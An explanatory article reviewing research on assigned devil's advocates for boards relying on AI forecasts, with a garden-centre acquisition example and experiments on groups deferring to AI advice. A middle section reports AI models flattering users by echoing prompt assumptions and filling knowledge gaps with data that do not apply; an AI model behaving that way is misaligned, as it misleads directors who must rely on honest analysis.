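# Assigned devil's advocates on boards that use AI-generated analysis: setting up, rotating and judging the role

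## What the role is, and what changes when the analysis comes from AI

A devil's advocate is someone assigned to argue against a proposal, whatever they privately think of it. Some company boards give one director this role before a large decision, and some of those decisions now rely on AI-generated forecasts, valuations or summaries.

Suppose the management of a chain of garden centres wants the board to approve the purchase of a smaller rival for £60 million. The case depends on a five-year sales forecast, which an AI model generated from the results of the chain's fourteen earlier takeovers. Two weeks ago the chair told one director, who rather likes the deal, to argue against it. She has the same papers as everyone else and about twenty minutes on the agenda, and she does not know how the model arrived at 11% growth a year.

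### What a board decides, and on what information

Management runs a company, and the board oversees management on behalf of the shareholders. The board hires and dismisses the chief executive, sets top pay, approves the accounts and the strategy, and decides on the largest commitments, such as acquisitions. Non-executive directors, who hold no management job in the company, typically meet only a few times a year, and many sit on several boards, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI*.

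Before each meeting, directors receive the board pack, which contains the papers for the decisions ahead. The law firm Lewis Silkin uses a 200-page pack as its example in *Faster, Smarter, Safer?* (2026). Nearly all of what a board knows comes from the management team it is supposed to oversee. In *Using AI in the Boardroom*, DeNicola, Berlin and Smilowitz treat this dependence as a constant threat to independent judgment. Larcker, Seru and colleagues explain in *The Artificially Intelligent Boardroom* (2025) that American law lets a board rely on what management tells it unless there are red flags. They add that many boards have turned out to be woefully uninformed about the risks their managers were taking.

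Boards have little meeting time to make up the difference. *AI, Cybersecurity Top Board Concerns* (Associations Now, 2026) summarises a Board Intelligence survey of directors, chief executives and finance chiefs in several countries. In it, 41% said their board spent half or more of its meeting time on past performance, and 86% of directors blamed rigid or inconsistent processes for delayed, rushed or poor decisions in the previous six months. Board Intelligence sells software to boards and has an interest in numbers like these, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but twenty minutes of organised objection still has to come out of a crowded agenda.

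### Devil's advocate, dialectical inquiry and authentic dissent

The director in the garden-centre case is a devil's advocate in the strict sense. She favours the purchase but argues against it because the chair gave her the job. She might attack the growth figure, the price, or the assumption that the rival's customers will stay. She does not have to offer an alternative.

In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a full counter-proposal on opposite assumptions, and the board debates it against the original. Management's plan assumes that the rival's customers will stay after the takeover. A counter-proposal would assume that they will leave, and would spend the £60 million on the chain's own website and delivery vans instead. The directors would then have two worked-out plans to compare, which takes far more preparation than a list of objections.

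Authentic dissent is disagreement from someone who holds the opposing view. Suppose another director once ran an online plant retailer, thinks the price absurd, and says so without prompting from the chair. Her arguments might match the devil's advocate's word for word, but her colleagues know she means it, and she will probably vote no. Experimenters have found that this difference can affect how a group thinks. Much of the appeal of a devil's advocate is that a board can schedule one, which it cannot do with authentic dissent.

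The term "devil's advocate" comes from the Catholic Church. From 1587 the Church had an official, formally the Promoter of the Faith and informally the *advocatus diaboli*, whose duty was to argue against candidates for sainthood. Pope John Paul II reduced the role in 1983. The psychologist Irving Janis applied the idea to government after studying failures of American foreign policy such as the Bay of Pigs invasion. He blamed them on groupthink, the tendency of a close group to protect its agreement at the expense of its judgment. In *Victims of Groupthink* (1972), he advised leaders to assign at least one member the role of devil's advocate whenever a group weighs policy alternatives. *Improving Executive Decisions by Formalizing Dissent* (Herbert and Estes, 1977) proposed a corporate version, in which a company formally assigns someone to dissent instead of waiting for a volunteer. A director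 has much less time than the Church's official did, perhaps a week with the board pack, while a case for sainthood could run for decades.

### How AI reaches the boardroom

AI-generated analysis here means any forecast, summary, valuation or recommendation that reaches the board and that an AI model wholly or largely produced. Much of it probably arrives in management's own papers. DeNicola and colleagues at the accounting firm PwC report that management teams already use AI to prepare board materials, including to analyse company data and research competitors and markets. It is hard to say how much of a typical board pack AI now produces, because the available surveys mostly ask about directors' own habits.

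The newest figures on those habits come from a survey of 104 directors of US public companies by the magazine Corporate Board Member and the research arm of Diligent, another seller of board software. Corporate Board Member reports in *As Board AI Use Rises, Rules And Oversight Remain Scarce* that 82% had used generative AI in their board work in the past six months, up from 66% in September 2025. About 30% had used it to summarise board books or meeting materials. According to Morrison (2026), in *AI*, the most common uses also included learning about unfamiliar technical topics and benchmarking against peers.

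Norway looks similar. The business school NHH surveyed board members there early in 2026, and its *AI in the Norwegian Boardroom* reports that 75% of them use AI in board work. About 40% used it to pre-read or summarise papers, and 22% to analyse data. NHH recruited partly through LinkedIn groups and a digital board platform, which may have attracted people who already like such tools.

Reported AI use is lower for the board as a whole. In PwC's 2025 survey of 556 directors, 35% said their boards had brought AI into their oversight role. The nearest later figures come from executives. In PwC and The Conference Board's *Board effectiveness* (2026), a survey published in May 2026, 99% of executives thought boards should use AI for oversight, and Corporate Compliance Insights reports that 35% said their own board did. The matching 35% figures are not evidence that use stood still, since the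 two surveys covered different groups. For scenario planning, a demanding task, Diligent's *Boards Double Down on Scenario Planning, but 90% Lack AI Tools* (January 2026) puts the share lower still, at 10% of US public company directors.

AI has probably entered boards through individual directors, before any collective decision to use it. In the survey behind Deloitte's *Board use of AI* (2026), 71% of corporate secretaries, in-house lawyers and other governance staff at public companies did not know whether their directors had used AI for meeting-related work in the previous six months. In the Corporate Board Member survey, 54% of directors said their company had no guidance on such use.

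National Law Review's *The Board Director's Playbook* describes a hypothetical director who, on the way to a meeting, pastes the details of a confidential acquisition into his personal ChatGPT account. The answer is confidently worded, but it omits a diligence concern and relies on a key assumption without support. He then quotes its conclusion to the board without saying where he got it. A devil's advocate who had prepared only against management's paper would not know that the director was quoting a second AI-generated analysis.

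A few organisations have given AI a role on the board or in supporting it. In 2014 the venture capital firm Deep Knowledge Ventures appointed an algorithm to its board with a vote on investments, though INSEAD Knowledge describes it as little more than a fast data analyst. In 2024 International Holding Company, based in the United Arab Emirates, appointed a "virtual human" named Aiden Insight as a board observer. It has no vote, but its contributions are recorded in the minutes. *Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first FTSE 100 company to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Lloyds' directors and executives reportedly use the agent for agenda planning and for analysis before meetings. Birchall also mentions a company that makes frequent acquisitions, where a director has AI argue against every deal.

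Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, has gone furthest. In October 2025 it announced in *First in the Region* (2025) that a system called SKAI had become an independent voting member of its board. SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model, and the material it analyses includes the board's decisions since 2008. By early January 2026 it had taken part in six meetings with three to seven items each. In *SKAI в "Самрук-Казына"* (2026), the news site BAQ.KZ reported the fund's managing director for digitalisation as saying that SKAI, like the other members, had voted for practically all of the items. The proposals may all have been good, but this voting record gives a board no reason to think that an AI member will supply the disagreement it lacks.

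The appointment also drew a legal objection from Kazakhstan's financial regulator, which told a shareholders' association that only a natural person may be a director, as the Russian agency TASS reported in *В Казахстане сочли незаконным прецедент с назначением ИИ управленцем АО*. SKAI has kept its seat. *Samruk-Kazyna as Shareholder*, a passage in the draft listing document of a railway company the fund owns, describes it as an additional member "on a pilot basis". A headhunter whom Birchall interviewed judged that such seats remain very uncommon elsewhere. So for nearly every board, AI-generated analysis means a paper or a director's notes, and a person has to answer for it.

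### How the analysis differs from a human adviser's paper

Boards have always relied on other people's analysis, and consultants and bankers make mistakes too. Three things change when the analysis comes from an AI model.

The first change is that the prose is no longer a clue to whether the analysis is sound. An analyst who doesn't understand the subject tends to show it with a vague paragraph or an oddly placed hedge, and an experienced director learns to question those passages. A language model can write equally smoothly whether the content is right or wrong. Larcker and colleagues point out that models do not always answer "I don't know" when they should, and may fill the gap with data that do not quite apply. They were writing in March 2025, and newer models make fewer such errors. But the remaining errors are no easier to spot from the writing, and a reader who has seen ten sound papers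 in a row will probably check the eleventh less carefully.

AI-generated analysis may also follow the framing of whoever wrote the prompt. A finance team that asks for "the growth case for this acquisition" may well get one. Kevin Morrell, a professor of strategy at Cranfield School of Management, argues in Board Agenda that a model's answers carry over the prompt's assumptions and flatter the user for holding them. His piece is opinion and cites no experiments. A bank that earns its fee when a deal closes also has reasons to be optimistic, but Morrell argues that a human adviser might at least push back.

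INSEAD Knowledge's interviews with board chairs include two cases in which a model reviewed a board's conclusions. A Finnish chair had ChatGPT review the results of a two-day strategy retreat. Its recommendations matched the board's, and the board became more confident. If the model was working from the board's own account of the retreat, that agreement was very weak confirmation. A Dutch chair had Claude re-examine four board conclusions. Its analysis supported three, and the directors went back and debated the fourth. A model can therefore do more than repeat what it is given, but a board cannot tell from agreement alone whether it has done so.

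Management can use the same tools to prepare for the board. Larcker and colleagues expect executives to prepare by asking AI for the flaws in their own proposals, and one chief executive told a directors' conference in October 2025 that he uses AI to predict what his directors will ask, according to Private Company Director's *AI*. This is good preparation and may well improve the proposal, but it also means that management will have polished answers to the obvious objections. A devil's advocate who raises only those will achieve little.

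The remaining difference is that nobody in the room may be able to explain how the analysis reached its result. A board can ask a consultant why she chose 11% rather than 7%, but when a model chose the figure, the finance director may know only its inputs and outputs. Pat Hedley and Sigal Zarmi, writing in Private Company Director, call this the black box and insist that "trust me" is no answer to people with legal duties. INSEAD Knowledge treats this as less of a concern, arguing that newer models explain the reasoning behind their recommendations. Those explanations help because a director can test a stated assumption, but they are also generated text and may not accurately describe how the model produced the number.

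In English law, directors' duties apply in full whether a finance director or a language model drafted a board paper, Lewis Silkin notes. A director who follows a model's output without critical thought risks breaching the duty to exercise independent judgment, according to Mondaq's *Deploying AI To Assist Board Decision-Making*.

Over-reliance means following AI advice when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. A board that always sided with its devil's advocate would be under-relying on AI whenever the analysis was right. In PwC's *2026 Annual Corporate Directors Survey* (2026), 35% of directors named over-reliance on AI outputs, and the resulting weakening of human judgment, among their top three AI risks, compared with 69% for cybersecurity, data and intellectual property. (This 35% is separate from the 35% for boards' use of AI.) Researchers have begun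 running experiments on whether groups resist bad AI advice better than individuals do.

Over-reliance is most dangerous in an out-of-distribution case, meaning one unlike those the model learned from, where its past accuracy is a poor guide. INSEAD Knowledge's research includes a similar but simpler failure that involved no advanced technology. A board approved a health and safety plan based on surveys of the company's own employees, which left out contractors. Incidents fell among employees but rose at the contractors' sites.

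The garden-centre forecast could fail in much the same way. All fourteen earlier takeovers were of out-of-town centres with a car park and a café. If the rival sells half its plants online, the model has no data on a comparable takeover, and its good record on the other fourteen is little evidence that it will be right about this one. The forecast would still give the 11% figure in the usual format.

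## What experiments on assigned dissent found

Researchers have tested assigned devil's advocates for decades, mostly in small groups of students and occasionally with managers. In most of these experiments, groups with one made better decisions than groups with no organised opposition. But someone who really disagreed usually improved a group's thinking more than someone assigned to disagree, and assigned dissent tended to leave people less committed to the decision. None of these groups had AI-generated analysis to debate. Other researchers have studied that situation separately.

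### Groups with and without a devil's advocate

Most of the favourable evidence comes from research on business strategy. In a typical experiment, small groups read a case about a company and recommend what it should do, and the researchers score the recommendations. Some groups use devil's advocacy, some use dialectical inquiry, and the rest serve as the comparison. The results depend heavily on what the comparison groups do. Members of a consensus group talk until they reach a decision everyone can accept, while members of an expert-based group receive one recommended plan with no organised criticism of it. A board that gets a single proposal from management is in much the same position as an expert-based group.

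In 1986 Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan compared consensus with two conflict methods, devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. Groups using either conflict method produced better recommendations and supporting assumptions than the consensus groups did. However, the consensus groups were more satisfied and more willing to accept their group's decisions.

Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner (1989), in *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches to Strategic Decision Making*, ran the comparison with fast-advancing middle managers who worked on strategic planning, a group much closer to a boardroom. Both conflict methods again led to significantly better decisions than consensus, with no difference between the two. The managers who used them also reported rethinking their own assumptions more. The groups worked through more than one decision, and with practice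 they made better decisions, reacted better to the process and took less time. This happened with all three approaches, so some of the gain may just come from getting used to the task. Still, a board that tries a devil's advocate once and finds the session awkward has probably not given the method a fair trial.

Organised conflict may help partly because it makes better use of a group's existing members. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared the quality of each group's work with that of its average member. Groups using devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry did significantly better than their average member, but consensus groups did not. A consensus group might include someone with a sharp view of the case and still settle on something no better than its members' average.

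Charles Schwenk statistically combined the results of the laboratory experiments in a 1990 meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy worked better than the expert-based approach. In *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision making*, Valacich and Schwenk (1995) had some groups meet in person and others work through computers. Groups using devil's advocacy developed and considered more alternative solutions than the expert-based groups, and chose better solutions. They also did better than the groups using dialectical inquiry.

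Other researchers disagree about whether devil's advocacy or dialectical inquiry works better. Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, in *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, gave 25 groups a complex planning task with no clear structure. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions but took longer to finish their plans. In contrast, *The Boundaries Extended* (1991) reports two business simulation experiments, with final-year business students and experienced managers, in which dialectical inquiry left groups better placed for the long term than devil's advocacy or consensus did. Participants also liked dialectical inquiry more.

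Fjermestad (2019), in *Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making*, reviewed 52 studies published over fifty years and found that experiments favour devil's advocacy, while case studies inside organisations support dialectical inquiry. A case study can rarely show what the company would have decided without the method, so the experiments deserve more weight on that point. But the case studies involved practising managers with a real strategy to decide, and the experiments mostly used students. The evidence does not settle which method is better, and for a board with twenty minutes on the agenda, the extra preparation that dialectical inquiry takes probably matters more than the difference in findings.

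### When each person knows something different

Psychologists call a problem a hidden profile when a group can find the best option only by pooling facts that its members hold separately. For example, the directors of a garden-centre chain are considering buying a rival, and all of them have read the same forecast. Only one knows that the rival's best site floods, and only one other has heard that its head buyer is about to leave. Neither fact alone would justify rejecting the deal, but the two together might.

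Group discussions tend to dwell on what everyone knew beforehand, as Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2006) explain in *Information sampling and group decision making*. When the shared facts favour a worse option, the group often picks it. In a board meeting, the shared facts are mostly those in the board pack.

*Uncovering hidden profiles* (Waddell, Roberto and Yoon, 2013) tested whether a devil's advocate could bring out facts that group members held separately. The groups worked on a murder mystery devised by the psychologist Garold Stasser, in which each member held a clue that the group needed. Some groups discussed the case freely, and others had one member acting as devil's advocate. According to Roberto (2012), the advocate was told to question assumptions, probe the group's reasoning and encourage the others to think differently. The groups with an advocate made better decisions.

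That job is broader than arguing against a proposal. Someone who keeps asking "how do we know that?" will draw out other people's clues even if she opposes nothing, so some of the gain may come from the questions and little from the opposition. Waddell and colleagues also warn that the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger. That would be a serious limit for a board, because a confident forecast that every director has read is shared information that can lead the group to overlook one person's doubt.

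*Implications of an Assigned Devil's Advocate Role in a Negotiations Context* (Kasi, 2018), a student thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, found a similar gain in a smaller study with a different task. Each of the 148 participants worked alone on a survival problem called Lost at Sea, and then groups of four agreed on a joint answer, with or without an assigned devil's advocate. The groups with an advocate gave more accurate answers.

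### The cost to the group

The same experiments also found drawbacks that a board might face even if its decision improves. In the experiment by Schweiger and colleagues, managers who used either conflict method accepted their group's decision less than managers in the consensus groups did. The murder-mystery groups with an advocate had more affective conflict, meaning anger and personal friction rather than disagreement about the case. In Kasi's groups, the advocate lowered members' sense of cohesion but not their trust in one another.

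Lower acceptance is partly a good sign. A director who has heard five serious objections to a £60 million purchase should be less sure of it than one who has heard none, even if she still votes yes. The friction is harder to excuse, because the directors have to oversee the takeover together after the vote. Waddell and colleagues worry that a group may pick the best option and then carry it out badly because of ill feeling. They recommend the technique only for teams that already have strong norms of critical thinking, which would rule out many of the boards that need it most.

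Researchers have separately studied whether teams that argue more perform better. They measured disagreement that arose in ordinary teamwork, where nobody was assigned to object, so their results can only suggest what a devil's advocate would do. They distinguish task conflict, which is disagreement about the work, from relationship conflict, which is personal. An early meta-analysis in 2003 found a correlation of −0.23 between task conflict and performance, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no correlation. By 2012, the estimate, based on 95 samples, was almost zero.

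de Wit, Greer and Jehn (2012), in *The paradox of intragroup conflict*, who produced that estimate, also found grounds for optimism about boards. The relationship was more favourable in top management teams than in other teams, and more favourable when researchers measured decision quality or financial results instead of overall performance.

The newer and larger meta-analysis, Yuan, Yin and Sun's *The Paradox of Team Conflict Revisited*, is less encouraging. It put the correlation for task conflict at −0.09 across 211 samples, and at −0.28 for relationship conflict. Unlike the earlier meta-analysis, it found no advantage for top management teams. For decision quality, the outcome a devil's advocate is meant to improve, the estimate was positive at 0.19 but rested on only eight samples. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, ran from −0.29 to 0.67,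 so disagreement might help decisions a lot or harm them.

These correlations do not show that arguing causes poor performance. A failing project can also cause arguments, and the negative relationship was stronger when members rated their own team, which suggests that their general mood affected their ratings. However, Yuan and colleagues found that task conflict was associated with worse performance where it was more closely tied to personal conflict, which is consistent with the murder-mystery result. A devil's advocate seems to be most useful when the argument stays on the proposal, but a board cannot assume that this will happen.

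How the dissenter behaves probably makes some difference. The Stanford researcher Lindred Greer studied teams in which one person, or a small minority, pointed out weaknesses in the team's approach. MacBride (2015) reports her conclusion that teams need a devil's advocate who is constructive and communicates carefully. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* reports that dissent improves a group's thinking more when the group's climate is accepting. Both studies looked mainly at people who dissented without being assigned to.

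### Devil's advocates compared with authentic dissenters

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years before she tested the role. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) includes her own account of two experiments, both published in 2001.

In one experiment, four people had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that ran from under $75,000 to over $525,000. They sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer, but Nemeth had programmed all the messages in advance. Every participant favoured a low award, and on the first ballot each was told that two of the others agreed with her. The fourth person appeared either to agree as well, to argue for a high award because she believed in it, or to argue for one because the experimenter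 had asked her to play devil's advocate. The dissenting arguments were identical whether the dissent was presented as authentic or assigned.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced authentic dissent produced the most thoughts of their own, rather than paraphrases of what they had read, and considered both sides. Those who had faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts supporting their original position than the authentic-dissent group did. Nemeth concluded that the role-play had led people to convince themselves they were right, which psychologists call bolstering. This would be a bad outcome for a board, because directors who already supported a deal would approve it with more confidence and a record of having challenged it.

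*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether people discount a devil's advocate only because they cannot tell what she really thinks. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds, and in every group an accomplice of the experimenters typed the same prepared dissent. In some groups she was an authentic dissenter. In others the experimenters had asked her to be devil's advocate, and the rest of the group either did not know her real view, knew that she disagreed with her script, or knew that she believed it. At the end, the participants wrote down as many solutions to the problem as they could.

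What the group knew about the devil's advocate's beliefs made no difference. Participants produced more solutions, and more creative ones, only when they had faced authentic dissent. Even a devil's advocate who openly believed the assigned position was less effective than a dissenter who made the same arguments unasked. If that holds for boards, the chair of the garden-centre chain has reason to hesitate before giving the role to the director who once ran an online plant retailer and already thinks the price is absurd. The formal assignment might make her colleagues take her less seriously.

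Nemeth's explanation is that people treat a role-player differently from a sincere dissenter because they cannot change a role-player's mind and she risks nothing by objecting. In an interview with Schlitz in *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she says that the jolt comes from meeting someone who believes something very different and has little to do with the information in the argument. This is her interpretation, since the experiments show that sincerity made a difference when the words stayed the same but do not identify the reason.

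German researchers reached a compatible result with more experienced participants and a different outcome measure. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) studied how 201 employees and managers from companies and public organisations, in groups of three, looked for further information once they leaned towards an option. Groups tend to choose material that supports their preference. For example, a board leaning towards buying a rival might ask for two more reports on the rival's strengths and none on its debts.

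The researchers varied whether a group's members had all privately preferred the same option or were split into a majority and a minority, and whether the group used devil's advocacy. Authentic disagreement did more to prevent one-sided searching than devil's advocacy did. Confidence appeared to explain much of the difference, because a group that is less sure of its choice has more reason to look at evidence against it.

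Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001), summarising their research on groups of two to seven people, report that devil's advocacy reduced the bias towards supporting information, but less than authentic dissent did. They also found that the bias appeared after a group had reached a preliminary decision, and grew with commitment and confidence. A devil's advocate who starts work after the board has informally agreed on the purchase therefore has a harder job.

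Most of these experiments end with a single decision, but a board may have to decide several times whether to keep funding the same project. Escalation of commitment is the tendency to persist with a losing course of action or put more into it. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009) had groups of three divide money between two alternatives over several rounds. As in the earlier German experiment, some groups started in agreement and others did not, and some had a devil's advocate. Escalation fell in the groups that had both authentic disagreement and a devil's advocate.

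This is only one experiment, but it suggests that a formal devil's advocate can make it easier for a doubtful minority to keep objecting in later rounds. If so, the garden-centre board would do best to let the former retailer speak for herself and still keep its assigned advocate, particularly when management asks for another £10 million next year.

### How both sets of results can be right

The garden-centre board could have no organised opposition, a devil's advocate who likes the deal, or a director who sincerely opposes it. The Schweiger experiments and Schwenk's meta-analysis mostly compare the first two cases, while Nemeth mainly compares the devil's advocate with the sincere opponent. These results are consistent with a devil's advocate being better than no opposition but worse than sincere dissent, and Frey and Schulz-Hardt found that order in their work on information search.

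The difference in comparisons also explains why two findings appear to conflict. Valacich and Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led groups to consider more alternatives than groups given an expert's plan or dialectical inquiry. Nemeth and colleagues found that it produced fewer solutions than authentic dissent. In their experiment, as Nemeth describes it, every group had a dissenter of some kind, so it could not show whether a devil's advocate is better than having no dissenter.

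The studies also measured different outcomes. The strategy researchers scored the group's final recommendation, while Nemeth examined individuals' thoughts about an injury case that had no correct amount of compensation to compare with their answers. People can write a page of thoughts defending their first view and still fix the weakest part of the plan, or think in a broad and balanced way and still choose badly. Better thinking should lead to better decisions on average, but Nemeth's two experiments did not test whether it did.

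Nemeth kept the arguments identical to isolate the effect of sincerity. That was right for her question, but it meant that an assigned advocate could not contribute anything a sincere one would not. On a real board, much of the benefit may come from preparation. Suppose the devil's advocate spends a week with the papers and discovers that all fourteen past takeovers were out-of-town centres with a car park. Her colleagues now have a new fact they can check, and it bears on the 11% forecast whether or not she likes the deal. The scripted dissenters had no chance to look for such a fact or to respond to what the others had said.

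The evidence that a devil's advocate bolsters people's first opinions more than no dissent would is thin. Nemeth's account compares participants who faced a devil's advocate with those who faced authentic dissent, so it cannot show that the first group defended themselves more than people who faced no dissent. The information-search research suggests the opposite, since devil's advocacy made groups somewhat less one-sided. If the bolstering effect is real, though, an advocate could be worse than none, so the risk is still worth watching for, especially when everyone in the room can easily answer her objections.

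If a director sincerely opposes the proposal, an assigned advocate is a poor substitute, and the chair should make sure the board hears that director's objection. When all the directors agree, as groups often do after months of hearing about a deal, the alternative to an assigned advocate is no opposition, and the experiments favour appointing one. Boards can also try to make an assigned objection more sincere, for instance through a written case against the decision, which Nemeth regards as close to authentic dissent.

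### What researchers have tested since 2015

Most of this evidence is old. There appears to be no direct replication of Nemeth's comparison since 2015, and no newer meta-analysis of assigned dissent to replace Schwenk's. Fjermestad's review brought the older studies together but did not retest them. Kasi's thesis contains one of the few recent experiments with an assigned advocate and a control group.

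The nearest recent work is Cohen and Berryessa's *The Role of the Dissenting Voter on Jury Deliberation Online* (2026), which ran seven mock juries over Zoom, each with five students and a trained confederate. The confederate had to dissent if the other five jurors agreed, and she did so in six of the seven juries. The researchers expected jurors to move towards her position. Instead, all six participants who had privately favoured "not guilty" before the discussion switched to "guilty". The study had no juries without a confederate, so it cannot show whether she helped or hurt, but a lone dissenter did not preserve the minority view. Cohen and Berryessa also caution that their confederate was not a devil's advocate in the usual experimental sense.

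Researchers also seem to have moved on to other questions. In *Who Plays Devil's Advocate?*, McIntyre, Hales and Moon (2026) developed a 26-item questionnaire on people's tendency to take up the role and validated it in four studies with 1,481 people in total. Their summary starts from the premise that devil's advocacy improves group decisions, which needs more qualification in light of the Nemeth and Schulz-Hardt results. Still, such a questionnaire might one day help a chair choose the director for the role.

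### How laboratory groups differ from a board

Even the best of these experiments is only a rough guide to how boards behave. Most participants were students. The important exceptions were the managers Schweiger studied and the 201 German employees and managers. No study described here randomly assigned real boards to work with or without a devil's advocate.

Laboratory groups usually break up after the experiment, whereas directors work and socialise with the same colleagues for years and may need their support for the next appointment. Kasi concluded from the loss of cohesion that devil's advocacy might suit one-off groups better than lasting ones. That is plausible, but a single session cannot show how reactions change over repeated meetings. The managers in the 1989 experiment reacted better with practice, so the friction might fade as directors get used to the role. It might also build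 up if the same director always has to object.

Laboratory groups rarely include anyone with power over the others. Fjermestad points out that leadership, which is present in the case studies, is missing from the experiments. On a board, the chair can end the discussion. A chief executive who proposed a deal is often in the room, knows far more about it than the devil's advocate, and may have rehearsed the answers. An experiment in which four equals discuss a murder mystery probably overstates how freely a junior director will press an objection.

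The stakes also differ, because directors have legal duties and can be personally liable, while a participant who picks the wrong suspect in a murder-mystery task loses nothing. Liability could make directors listen more carefully to a well-prepared objection, or it could encourage them to stage one so that it appears in the minutes, with little interest in the answer. The experiments cannot show which effect is stronger because their participants faced no liability.

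Decisions in the experiments are also much easier to judge than a takeover. A murder mystery has a culprit, and when a business case has no single right answer, researchers score the recommendation soon afterwards. The experimenters could therefore tell that devil's advocacy improved decisions. The garden-centre directors will have to wait five years to find out whether sales grew by 11% a year, and by then the weather, interest rates and a new competitor will all have affected the figure. They will never see the results of the purchase they turned down, or of the one they would have made without a devil's advocate.

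## What experiments found when groups had AI advice to challenge

In one experiment, groups caught fewer of an AI model's errors than individuals did. In a follow-up, a devil's advocate improved groups' decisions a little, but not reliably in the unfamiliar cases where the model was weakest. The devil's advocates in these AI experiments were all software, so the results are only indirect evidence about a director in the role.

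### Groups followed the model more than individuals did

In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (2023), Chiang, Lu and colleagues asked 326 people from an online work platform to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw a short profile of each defendant, including age, race, criminal record and current charge, along with the prediction of COMPAS, a commercial risk-assessment tool that many American states have used. Ninety-three participants decided alone. The rest formed 92 groups of two or three, discussed each case in a chat window and had to agree on an answer.

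The groups followed COMPAS more often than the individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. When it was wrong, the groups followed it 68% of the time, even though they had talked each case through, and the individuals 53%. When it was right, the groups rejected it 24% of the time and the individuals 37%. The benefit and the harm roughly cancelled out. The groups were right in 57.8% of cases and the individuals in 55.3%, a difference that could easily be chance.

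The effects cancelled out partly because COMPAS was right on only 57% of the cases in the pool. If the model had been right on 90% of cases, and groups and individuals had each followed it as often as they followed COMPAS, the groups would have scored about 72% and the individuals about 61%. These figures are only illustrative, since people would probably trust a better model more. Still, a group's extra trust makes it more accurate when the model is good, and less accurate when the model is poor or the case is unlike those in its training data.

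The chat logs show that some groups opened their discussion with the model's prediction, and some members cited it to support their own view. Other groups used it to settle arguments. One participant wrote, "Well I guess since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine." A board could do the same if two directors disagreed about whether sales would grow by 7% or 11% and the chair suggested keeping the model's figure. That would end the discussion even though the directors' disagreement was a reason to examine the forecast. The experiment may exaggerate this habit, because the groups had to agree and nearly half of them had only two members, who could not outvote each other.

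Chiang and colleagues measured how far a defendant's race and the seriousness of the charge influenced each person's predictions. Groups whose members differed more on this measure relied on the model less but were no more accurate. A devil's advocate could easily have the same effect on a board, making it more sceptical of AI advice but no better at telling good advice from bad.

The groups' one advantage was that they lost little confidence when they went against the model, whereas individuals were less sure of their decision. When they correctly overruled a wrong prediction, groups rated their confidence at 4.09 out of 5 and individuals rated theirs at 3.81. A director reviewing a forecast alone may drop a sound objection that she would keep if a colleague agreed with it.

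Another experiment used executives, who are closer to directors than online workers are. Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders asked them to forecast Nvidia's share price one month ahead. As Dataconomy (2025) reports, each executive first made a private forecast. The researchers then randomly assigned some to discuss the share in small groups and others to consult ChatGPT without talking to their peers. Those who used ChatGPT made worse forecasts.

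The task involved one famous share over a short period, so the result depends partly on how Nvidia's price happened to move. No participant had both ChatGPT and a discussion, whereas directors normally have an AI-generated paper and colleagues to discuss it with, as the groups in the reoffending experiment did. Talking to peers may well be better than asking ChatGPT alone, but those peers may defer too readily to a model once they have seen its answer.

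### A devil's advocate in the chat

Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) ran the closest test of a devil's advocate against AI advice, reported in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*. They used the same reoffending task with 350 people in 120 groups, most of which had an AI devil's advocate in their chat.

This time the researchers built their own model and designed it to do poorly on one type of defendant. They trained it on past records that excluded Black defendants with fewer than ten previous adult offences, which made those defendants out-of-distribution cases. Each group judged eight defendants, including two of the excluded type. The researchers drew all eight from a pool in which the model was right on 37.5% of the excluded type and 62.5% of the others.

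Participants had no warning of this weakness. They had practised on eight other cases, and the model got six right, but none of the practice defendants was of the missing type. The model's reasonable record in practice was therefore irrelevant to two of the decisions ahead of them. The garden-centre board would be in a similar position with a rival that sells half its plants online.

For each defendant, participants made a private prediction, saw the model's prediction, discussed the case and then decided by majority vote. The devil's advocate ran on GPT-3.5, a large language model that is now well behind newer ones, and had four versions. Two argued against the prediction participants had been shown, and two argued against whatever most of the group had initially predicted. For each target, one version posted three short criticisms at the start and nothing after that, while the other stayed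 in the discussion and replied when someone argued for the position it opposed.

| Devil's advocate | Groups | Result compared with groups that had none |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24 | |
| Opposed the model, at the start only | 28 | Followed correct advice slightly more, not significant (p = 0.062) |
| Opposed the model, throughout | 28 | More accurate by 0.135 standardised units (p = 0.047) |
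| Opposed the majority, at the start only | 23 | No significant difference |
| Opposed the majority, throughout | 17 | No significant difference |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the devil's advocate had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05. One standardised unit is the typical spread in results among groups that judged the same defendant. Since each decision was either right or wrong, 0.135 units is at most about seven percentage points, or roughly half an extra correct decision in eight.

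That would be worth having, but the evidence is fragile. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.002 to 0.269, so the true effect might be close to zero. Chiang and colleagues also compared four versions with the control groups on three measures, and one p-value in twelve comparisons could easily fall below 0.05 by chance.

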